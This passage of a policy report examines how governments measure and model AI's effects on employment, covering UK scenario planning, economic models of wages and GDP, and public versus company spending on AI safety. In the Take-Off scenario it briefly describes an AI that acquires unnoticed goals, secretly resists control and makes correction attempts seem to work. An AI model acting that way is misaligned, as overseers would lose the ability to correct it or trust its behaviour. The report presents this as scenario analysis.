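A French study found results similar to the American payroll results. *Generative AI*, written by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France in October, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

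The new findings make it harder to dismiss the slowdown in hiring young people as a quirk of one American payroll company's data, but they don't overturn the older conclusion that total employment has held up. In light of them, Britain's January assessment looks cautious but mostly right, apart from its outdated 13% figure.

### What the United States collects

The White House's Action Plan calls for the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub to publish its analyses regularly and directs federal statistical agencies to use data they already have. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and the monthly household survey records people's jobs. Neither source can show what happened to a young accountant after her firm bought an AI system. The business survey doesn't follow individual workers, and the household survey has too few people of each age in each occupation.

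Some of the quickest figures currently come from a private company, ADP, which runs a monthly dashboard with Stanford University based on payroll records. Nela Richardson of ADP Research reported that employment in the occupations highly exposed to AI was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while it had grown by 0.6% in the least exposed ones. The government could produce similar figures for the whole country, but payroll tax records usually show a person's earnings and not their occupation.

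In November 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report jobs they had decided not to fill. This matters because the evidence so far points to reduced hiring rather than increased layoffs.

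Employers may not know whether AI caused a job loss. If someone leaves and four colleagues with AI tools absorb the work, a manager could blame AI, a tight budget or a quiet year. Companies also have reasons to slant their answers, since blaming AI can make layoffs look modern to investors, while blaming the economy might avoid bad publicity. Employers' reports would still be useful if the Labor Department compared them with actual hiring, but they wouldn't be enough on their own to establish the cause.

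### Who has the missing data

Measuring AI's effect on jobs requires linking AI companies' usage records with governments' records of pay and employment. Suppose a firm adopts AI and its hiring of juniors falls from 100 a year to 80, while junior hiring at a similar firm without AI falls from 100 to 90. The difference of ten hires a year is only a first estimate of AI's effect, because firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways, such as growing faster or already planning to cut costs.

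Britain's AIEI is trying to assemble this kind of evidence. The UK government promised to form a working group by the end of June 2026 with the four AI companies that signed its joint statement. The companies agreed to share insights that build partly on what they already publish, a much weaker commitment than handing over records of which firms use AI and how much. They would have good reasons to refuse to share those records, which could reveal their customers' secrets.

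The institute may learn more about what happens inside firms from its agreements with more than 20 employers. But the employers volunteered, and a company proud of how it treats its staff is more likely to volunteer than one about to replace them. LinkedIn's data cover many more firms, though mostly the kinds of workers who keep an online profile. Tax and survey records would help correct both problems if the AIEI gets to use them. The Chancellor gave the institute an extra £23 million in the Budget, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

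Researchers already depend heavily on AI companies for data. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by work task and by whether the person hands over the task (automation) or works on it with the model (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to separate the two kinds of use, which an exposure score alone couldn't have done. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, but had no clear link with collaboration. Anthropic's own economists also found small falls in employment for young people in highly exposed jobs, a result that goes against the company's commercial interest.

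The index covers only one company's products, Claude itself classifies the conversations, and almost all manual jobs score zero. It can show that someone asked for help with a spreadsheet, but not whether their employer then hired one fewer assistant.

OpenAI researchers helped create the exposure scores that the American payroll study mainly uses, and Australia's official scores are based on the same method. OpenAI has also tested models on more than 1,300 tasks taken from professionals' real work, which took experts seven hours on average. In 2025, the best model matched or beat the experts nearly half the time. However, the tasks came with clear instructions, which real work often lacks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI economists and outside academics, found that more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work, so governments that study only jobs will miss much of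 what people do with AI.

### Effects outside work

AISI has begun to measure some of those other uses. For its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it surveyed about 2,000 British adults and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. If the sample was representative, roughly two million adults use AI this way every day.

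A survey like this counts users but can't show whether they were better or worse off. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might be avoiding their friends, or might have nobody else to talk to. AISI also studied an online community for users of AI companions. When the service stopped working, many posted about feeling anxious or sleeping badly. This suggests some had become dependent on it, but people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

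The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays outside researchers to study how society could cope with AI's side effects. *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, chosen from more than 300 applications. At the Alan Turing Institute, researchers are studying how AI-generated disinformation could worsen public disorder during an emergency. Another project, with Britain's workplace safety regulator, deals with AI in high-hazard industries. Others cover training for union members and whether automation weakens machine operators' skills.

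These grants total at most £4 million and mostly fund work on preventing harm rather than measuring how common it is. Employment statistics go back decades, so economists can at least compare the years before and after ChatGPT. Nobody has a similar record of how often people confided in a machine or believed a fake video in 2015. AISI could start one now by asking the same questions every year.

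## How governments model future job loss and social disruption

Employment statistics, however accurate, can only show how AI has already affected jobs. To plan for 2030, officials write scenarios, and economists build models that turn assumptions about AI into figures for output, wages and unemployment. Both methods rely on guesses about how employers and displaced workers will behave.

### Five futures for 2030

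The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The office wrote it with AISI and the science department to update its 2023 scenarios. For the original set, more than 70 experts helped the office choose five factors that were important and very hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. The office described two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gives 32 possible futures.

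The office then compared each pair of outcomes and dropped the implausible combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, so they could have excluded a likely future because it was too similar to another.

The 2026 update made labour displacement a sixth factor. It had been part of the "level of use" factor, which combined how widely people use AI with how that use affects their jobs. A hospital where every doctor uses AI, for example, may employ as many doctors as before. The office also revised the evidence and added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. The office scores each factor from 1 to 5, and a high security score means AI is safer.

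| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Security | Displacement | Britain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Little extra growth; job losses mostly in junior and routine work |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Some extra growth; layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; frequent cyber-attacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | An economic boom with stable unemployment |
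| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Unemployment as high as in a recession, and weaker growth |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | Rapid growth, even higher unemployment, and AI that secretly resists control |

A score of 1 represents the lowest level the office thinks plausible for 2030. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all software. Six factors, each scored on a five-point scale, allow 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios are a very small sample of what could happen.

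### Equally capable AI, with opposite results for workers

Transformation Economy is the scenario that would worry a finance minister most. It unfolds in steps:

1. From 2029, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, for much less than the worker's pay.
2. Some firms use it to produce more, but most automate the jobs. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, while experienced experts stay in demand.
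3. New jobs appear in work that needs manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Only half of the people AI replaced find work, often for lower pay.
4. People who have lost jobs or income spend less. This cancels almost all the growth that economists would have expected from such advanced AI.
5. Two American companies supply most of the AI, and Britain rents more of its computing power from elsewhere in Europe, so much of the profit goes abroad.
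6. The government collects less tax on wages and pays out more in benefits.

The third step matters most, and the figure of one half is a judgement. If nine in ten displaced people quickly found similar jobs, consumer spending would fall much less and the later steps would mostly not happen.

In Augmented Growth, AI has the same capability score, but the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Wages rise about as fast as they did in the 2000s, and workers spend the extra money in restaurants and on builders, which creates jobs that have little to do with AI. The office thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. But many workers lose skills and can't do their jobs when the AI fails, and the barriers that protect jobs might not last.

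AI is fairly safe in both scenarios, so good safety research wouldn't prevent mass unemployment and could even contribute to it. The Government Office for Science points out that people are likely to give secure systems more autonomy and less supervision, which makes it easier to replace workers. For example, a bank that doesn't trust an AI agent with its customers' money has to keep paying someone to check it. This is a good reason for AISI and the AIEI to work together.

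### Racing in the Take-Off scenario

Take-Off assumes that AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, while China nationalises its AI industry and stays close behind. Each side fears that even a small lead could let the other disable its defences. The Americans therefore hand critical systems to their best AI early and dismiss warnings about it. That AI acquired goals during training that nobody notices, and every attempt to fix its behaviour seems to work.

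The office assumes that leaders in a close race will cut precautions, whereas the formal race models derive the conditions under which they would. The scenario is therefore useful for considering what Britain would do in such a world, but it isn't evidence that racing would lead to it.

In Take-Off, as in Transformation Economy, only half of displaced workers find new jobs. Yet growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, because wealthy people buy luxuries and investors fund AI infrastructure in Britain. The two scenarios reach opposite conclusions about growth because the office assumed that owners' spending could replace workers' spending in Take-Off but not in Transformation Economy.

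### Estimating the effect on output, task by task

Most economic models of AI start with a simple multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with the AIEI's chair, Simon Johnson, estimated that year that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and make them about 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year, the figure quoted in the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The method is still useful, but he chose his numbers before AI agents could do much.

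Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a newer and more detailed model of the American economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it sells AI, though the results aren't especially flattering. Jones is the economist who estimated how much society should spend on AI safety. The first five rows of the table below are assumptions for 2030, and the rest are results. "Cognitive jobs" covers management, professional, sales and office work.

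| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses where AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
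| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The first two rows mean that people use AI for 4%, 12% or 30% of all work. A 35% gain in productivity cuts the cost of a task by 26%, so simple multiplication gives a GDP gain of 4% × 26%, or about 1%, in the modest case. The gains in the other two cases are 4.3% and 16.5%. The full model's GDP gains are larger, partly because automation makes investment more profitable, which leads to more machines and data centres. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts American GDP in the extreme case about $11 trillion a year higher by January 2030 than it would be without AI.

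Unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the modest case. In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. An electrician could then be much better off, while an accountant could struggle to find any job.

The model probably understates the damage in its worst case. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effect of weak consumer demand, which is the fourth step of Transformation Economy. It also assumes that a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns a normal electrician's wage. On the other hand, office software has never been observed to make an economy grow by 15% a year, and every assumption behind that figure is extreme.

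The most useful finding for governments may be that almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The mostly reassuring employment figures so far are therefore consistent with either a modest change or the beginning of an extreme one. A government that waits for the data to show which is happening could have very little time to act.

Official estimates have tended to be modest. Korinek and colleagues say that work at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found gains of the same order as their modest case. Grattan's *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?* (2026) reports that Australia's Treasury thinks AI has had limited effects on jobs so far but expects them to accelerate unevenly across sectors. *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), an opinion article in The New Daily, argues that the Treasury's long-term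 forecast includes only enough benefit from AI to roughly maintain the status quo. The American public expects more than these official estimates, since typical answers in a survey of 10,980 adults for the Anthropic Institute paper implied an outcome close to the substantial case.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

A country's economy can grow while its workers' wages fall. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who say wages depend on "a race between automation and capital accumulation". Automation pushes people into the tasks that machines can't yet do, where they compete with each other and wages fall. More capital (machines, computers and buildings) raises the output of the automated part of the economy, which increases demand for the remaining human work.

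A model much simpler than theirs shows both effects. Suppose a worker and a machine produce the same amount of any task that both can do, and each task always gets the same share of spending. If β is the share of tasks that machines do and k is the number of machines per worker, the wage is

w = (k × (1 − β) / β)^β

| Share of tasks that machines do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
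|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 3.41 | 2.05 |
| 60% | 4 | 4.50 | 1.80 |
| 60% | 8 | 6.83 | 2.73 |
| 100% possible | 8 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

When machines take over more tasks but their number stays the same, output rises by 32% and wages fall by 12%. Wages return to their original level once there are about 24% more machines, and if the number of machines doubles, wages end up a third higher than at the start. In the last row, machines can do every task, so a worker is worth exactly as much as one machine. The wage then falls to less than half its original level, even though output is at its highest.

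Korinek and Suh reach similar conclusions. In their model, if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity and machines pass that limit, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how important natural resources are and what kind of technology people invent. Customers may also insist on dealing with a person. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. This preference could protect some jobs in therapy and teaching, but probably few in invoice processing.

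### A worked example for Britain

None of these models gives an unemployment rate for Britain in 2030, but a forecaster might estimate one as follows. Britain's labour force is about 36 million people. Unemployment was 4.9% in the three months to February 2026, according to Pound Sterling Live, which leaves about 34.2 million in work. The government's January assessment put 32% of workers in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity. The other figures in this illustration are assumptions.

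| Step | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in those jobs | 32% of 34.2 million | 10.9 million |
| Workers who lose their jobs | 20% of 10.9 million | 2.2 million |
| Workers who find another | 50% of 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Workers still unemployed | 2.2 million − 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

An extra 1.1 million unemployed people would raise the unemployment rate by 3 percentage points to 7.9%. The peak after the 2008 financial crisis was about 8.5%. The result depends heavily on two assumptions, one about employers and one about displaced workers.

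| Unemployment rate | 80% find another job | 50% find another job | 25% find another job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lose their jobs | 5.5% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| 20% lose their jobs | 6.1% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 40% lose their jobs | 7.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% |

The outcomes in this table range from slightly higher unemployment to the worst since the 1930s. The share of people who find new jobs matters about as much as the share who lose them, and it is the one a government can do more to change. The table leaves out workers who give up looking for a job, so the real harm could be greater than the unemployment rate suggests.

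Unemployment also depends on how quickly jobs are lost. If 2.2 million people lost their jobs in a single year, unemployment would jump before most of them could find new work. If the same losses were spread evenly over ten years and each person took a year to find work, only about 220,000 of them would be unemployed at any time, or 0.6% of the labour force.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) assumed slow change. In its most likely scenario, nearly 1.5 million British workers lose their jobs, but the losses peak at about 100,000 a year around 2040, according to Vickers in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* In its most damaging scenario, 3 million people lose their jobs, with a peak of 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s. The Transformation Economy scenario has large, sudden changes from 2029. AI might well be good enough by then,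 but most firms would also have to reorganise within a year or two, and most British firms weren't using AI at all in mid-2025.

### What job losses would cost the Treasury

Unemployment costs the government money in lost taxes and extra benefits. Suppose each of the 2.2 million lost jobs paid £35,000. At current British rates, income tax and both kinds of national insurance on that salary come to about £10,800 a year. If the 1.1 million people who stay unemployed also receive £5,000 each in benefits, they cost the Treasury about £17 billion a year. The other 1.1 million find new jobs, and if those pay 20% less, the Treasury loses about another £3 billion.

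Higher profits could replace some of this money, but that depends on who makes them. An employer who replaces a worker earning £35,000 saves £39,500, including national insurance.

| What AI costs the employer per job | Extra corporation tax at 25% | Net cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £16 billion | About £5 billion |
| £35,000, paid to a foreign supplier taxed abroad | £2.5 billion | About £18 billion |

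The number of lost jobs is the same in both rows. In the second row, most of the savings go to the company that sells the AI, as in Transformation Economy, and a foreign government taxes the profit. The calculation leaves out savings that companies pass on to customers as lower prices. Those customers would spend the money on something else, and some of it would reach the Treasury through VAT.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, warned in September 2026 that tax receipts could fall and welfare costs rise if AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared (*Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, International Business Times UK, 2026). The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan has suggested charging employers the equivalent of national insurance for each AI agent that does work people used to do. A Treasury minister rejected the idea on the grounds that robots aren't employees.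 A bigger problem with the proposal is that nobody can sensibly count agents, because one program can run as a single agent or as a thousand.

### What official modellers are working on

The AIEI wants to combine this work. According to the UK government's prospectus, the institute will develop scenarios for the short, medium and long term with the Government Office for Science, AISI, the Bank of England and others. It will estimate a plausible range for output, jobs, prices and public finances under different paths for AI, and check how much the results depend on assumptions such as how easily AI can replace workers and how demand responds. These are the right assumptions to test because they account for most of the difference between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The institute also plans to study Britain's dependence on foreign computing power, which could determine who taxes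 the profits.

Better measurements would narrow some of these ranges. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study, run with the former Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity on common work tasks. The study aimed for a representative sample of British workers. Its results could replace one of the guesses in a task-based model, though a worker who finishes a task faster in a study may not produce more over a year.

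The Bank of England cares about job losses because unemployed people may miss mortgage payments, which hurts banks, and banks that have lost money lend less to businesses. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank planned to work through a scenario of a full AI shock and would consider including a surge in loan defaults in its tests of banks. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and told MPs in April that it was running scenarios and simulations, including some that test whether AI agents in financial markets might all trade the same way at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

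In October the Bank of England was still considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November it confirmed a narrower plan to include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms keep operating in a crisis, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test deals with cyber-attacks, so it won't show whether a bank could survive if a tenth of its borrowers lost their jobs.

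### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that this kind of uncertainty can't be resolved by "collecting more data or calculating probabilities". An invented probability, such as 15%, would also give officials false confidence, and they might ignore all but the most likely scenario.

Ministers still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, but they can sometimes do so without a precise probability. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £2 billion and would save £30 billion in a world like Transformation Economy but nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth funding if the chance of that world is above 1 in 15, so a minister who can't say whether the chance is 10% or 40% should fund it either way.

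More seriously, readers will tend to treat the middle scenarios as the most likely. The office describes AI progress in them as a continuation of current trends, with models completing tasks that could take a person a month or longer. But it also cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks models could complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2027, and even if the length doubled only every seven months, they would do so in spring 2028. Software is easier to automate than most work, and a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most employers, so 2029 may still be reasonable for office jobs in general. But AI capability could easily advance faster than the middle scenarios assume.

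### No government response, and little about society

The scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, because a department can't test its own policy against a future that already includes it. The health department has used the three scenarios with the most capable AI in this way, asking clinicians, regulators and other experts what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system.

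Leaving out policy responses probably makes the outcomes look too bleak. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* argues that if AI lowered inflation and put many people out of work, central banks would probably cut interest rates and governments would spend more or tax less. These measures would help with weak demand but do less for a 50-year-old payroll clerk whose skills nobody wants, and a government already losing tax revenue might find it hard to borrow much more. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of economists called in July 2026 for immediate action on AI's economic effects.

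The office also acknowledges that its six factors don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality. The scenarios mention some of these effects. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance, and in Transformation Economy there are large anti-AI protests. But the scenarios don't estimate how many people would be affected or what would make these effects more likely. A council planning mental health services could use them to identify risks, but not to decide how many therapists to hire. AISI's surveys of emotional reliance on AI could eventually supply some of the missing numbers.

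### Whether to publish bad news

Ministers have a political reason to keep alarming forecasts private. Vickers quotes a Whitehall source as saying the government had commissioned several pieces of research on AI and jobs, "none of it for external consumption". Diana Johnson, then employment minister, told Parliament that the work and pensions department had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment, but that the government was planning for a range of outcomes. Her answer and the source's claim could both be true if other departments had done the research, but MPs could not have learned of it from her answer.

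The government has since become more open. *AI Scenarios 2030* warns of mass unemployment and even existential harm. But it uses the phrase "recession-era levels" instead of a percentage, and it gives no figure for lost tax. The AIEI will be able to supply such figures, but it has promised to publish only "selected analysis" where this supports open debate.

Governments have some good reasons to keep such forecasts secret. A government forecast that accountancy jobs would disappear could stop students from training as accountants, and if the forecast were wrong, there would be a shortage in five years. Frightened families might spend less and bring on some of the unemployment they feared. Officials may also give franker advice when they don't expect it to be published.

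Keeping official estimates private won't reassure people, who are already worried. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that half of the British public expected AI's economic impact to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. Keeping the estimates private also prevents outside economists from finding mistakes. The Bank of England already publishes stress tests in which unemployment rises to 8.5%. It explains that they are tests of severe events, and people don't rush to withdraw their money. The AIEI could publish its worst cases in the same way, with the assumptions beside them, so that anyone who disagreed could change an assumption and see how the results changed.

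## How public spending compares with company spending

AISI and CAISSI have about $95 million a year between them to test AI and research its risks. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other lasting assets. The gap is huge on any measure, but dividing one number by the other exaggerates it, because most of the companies' money doesn't pay for research.

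### What each public body gets

Until October 2026, the plan was to cut AISI's annual budget by 9%, before inflation, and then hold it flat. DSIT (2025), the science department that then ran the institute, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". Over those four years, the department planned to spend £240 million on AISI and £558 million on the National Measurement System, which maintains units such as the kilogram.

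The Chancellor, John Healey, added to this in his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists another £120 million for AISI but gives no period. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three full financial years left in the 2025 plan, it will have £100 million a year in total.

Research on AI and jobs gets less funding. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists £23 million over three years for the AIEI and £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. Together these come to nearly £18 million ($24 million) a year, more than the United States spends on CAISSI.

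The EU AI Office is harder to compare because the European Commission pays for it out of wider budgets. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure included people who promote AI in European industry as well as those who supervise it.

The company figures come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The pound conversion comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million in October.

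| Body or purpose | Years | Amount | Dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million | $89 million | DSIT |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | $81 million | DSIT |
| AISI, extra money | Not given | £120 million in total | $54 million if spent over three years | HM Treasury |
| CAISSI, appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Roll Call |
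| CAISSI, temporary loan | Two years | $10 million in total | $5 million | Transformer |
| EU AI Office | – | Part of wider Commission budgets | – | – |
| AIEI | Three years | £23 million in total | $10 million | Stan |
| Other UK research on AI and jobs | Every year | £10 million a year | $13 million | HM Treasury |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | $740 billion | $740 billion | Fortune |

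### Why the published ratios of UK to US funding differ

Transformer wrote in July that AISI had "almost six times" the funding of CAISI, the American centre. In November ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Little had changed in between, and the two ratios seem to rest on different budget figures. With pounds converted to dollars, the first fits AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 divided by $15 million, which includes half of CAISI's two-year loan. The second fits AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 divided by the $10 million appropriation alone.

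Both are reasonable, but the second is a better guide to the future because the loan will run out. If AISI's budget rises to £100 million and Congress keeps CAISI at $10 million, the British budget will be about 13 times the American one.

Estimates of the staffing ratio are further apart. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, while the software trade association quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee says ten times as many. They may have counted at different dates, or one may have counted only technical experts, of whom AISI has more than a hundred.

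### Why the $740 billion figure misleads

The four companies' capital spending is about 7,700 times the combined yearly budgets of AISI and CAISSI, or about 5,000 times if AISI gets its extra money over three years. The companies spend as much as AISI's planned £60 million every 57 minutes.

But data centre owners will use most of their machines to serve customers, for example by storing companies' files, choosing advertisements or answering chatbot users' questions. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Some of the computing capacity goes to research, since Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers, but the spending plans don't show how much.

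Company spending on chips also lasts longer than public spending on staff. A chip bought in 2026 will still be running in 2029, while a public tester's salary has to be paid again every year.

The ratio is still useful for showing how quickly the companies can add computing power, and therefore how much more the testers may soon have to test. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their planned increase for 2026 was $330 billion, while AISI planned to cut its own spending that year.

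### Spending on safety inside companies, by donors and in universities

It would be fairer to compare what governments and companies each spend on safety, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long safety reports about their models and no regular figures for how many people work on safety or how much computing power those people get. Even an honest company would struggle to produce those numbers, because some work serves both safety and sales. For example, an engineer who stops a model from inventing legal cases makes it safer and easier to sell to lawyers.

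The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

| Share of that computing used for safety (assumed) | Value | Compared with AISI and CAISSI's $95 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | About half |
| 5% | $250 million | 2.6 times |
| 10% | $500 million | 5 times |

These sums leave out salaries, every other developer and two years of growth, so the leading companies together very likely spend more on safety than the public testers do. That supports the argument that companies will do most of the safety research, but it doesn't show that they spend enough. Even a company that used 10% of its computing for safety would use nine times as much for everything else.

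Some company money already goes to public projects. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical support to a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats. The full £200 million would exceed three years of AISI's planned budget, but the companies may give less, and the credits probably cost them less to provide than their stated value.

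OpenAI has also given £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project has over £27 million for some 60 pieces of research, or about £450,000 each. So about a fifth of the money comes from a company whose models AISI tests. The grants go to outside researchers rather than the testers, so this isn't a scandal, but it would become a problem if OpenAI's share kept growing.

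Private donors fund safety research on a similar scale to governments. In early 2025 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single funding call, half of what AISI expected to spend in a year. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has argued for a stronger CAISSI.

Another measure is the share of AI research papers that are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that it was about 2% for papers published from 2017 to 2022. The figure is old, depends on what counts as safety, and leaves out work that companies don't publish, which may or may not be about safety. Still, it is much less extreme than one in 7,700 and is probably closer to how researchers divide their time.

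### Public money for more capable AI

Governments also fund AI capability. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, has £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AI is UKRI's largest area of investment, and the £400 million a year it receives is nearly seven times AISI's planned budget.

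The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, began in April 2026 with up to £500 million, and the Budget added £60 million. Another £60 million will support its scheme for buying research and development. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer. The supercomputer's chips will cost £400 million, which is more than AISI's four-year budget, including the extra £120 million.

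Some of the new money pays for defences against AI, which could also count as safety spending. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that £40 million will go to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

| Purpose | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and British AI firms | UKRI, hardware plan, Sovereign AI Fund and its procurement scheme | £3.3 billion |
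| Testing and safety research | AISI to 2029/30, with the extra £120 million | £360 million |
| Defence against AI-related threats | Biosecurity (£165 million), a centre for finding software flaws (£70 million), cyber shield (£60 million), agentic security unit (£40 million) | £335 million |

Britain therefore plans to spend about nine times as much on capability as on AISI, or about five times as much as on safety and defence together. Both ratios are rough, because the programmes run for different periods and some of the money may be counted twice.

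"Capability" also covers a lot of harmless work. UKRI's priorities include "responsible and trustworthy AI", and a system that spots faults on a railway line doesn't bring superintelligence closer. Safety researchers can also use public computers. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a national computing resource that is free for researchers, businesses and start-ups, and a university team could use it to look for weaknesses in an open-weight model.

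The whole £3.3 billion is about $4.4 billion, or a little over two days of the four companies' capital spending. It may help British firms and laboratories, but it won't make Britain a serious competitor at the frontier. AISI's £60 million a year has helped make it one of the few organisations in the world that examine new models before release. Testing looks like much better value for a government that wants some influence over frontier AI.

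The American imbalance looks larger. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) appeared in July, the same month the White House's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is more than 300 times CAISSI's funding this year, though it will presumably cover several years and many fields of science.

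Congress may also make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The programme has run as a pilot since 2024 and gives academic researchers and students computing power, data and tools. The House science committee backed the proposal by 29 votes to 0 in June. Obernolte, who sponsored it, worries that advanced research could otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call. Supporters of independent assessment could accept this argument for public spending on AI capabilities, because outsiders can check research only if they can afford to repeat it.

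### Attempts to raise CAISSI's budget

The bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only sets how much an agency may receive. A separate appropriations law provides the money, so Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only $10 million.

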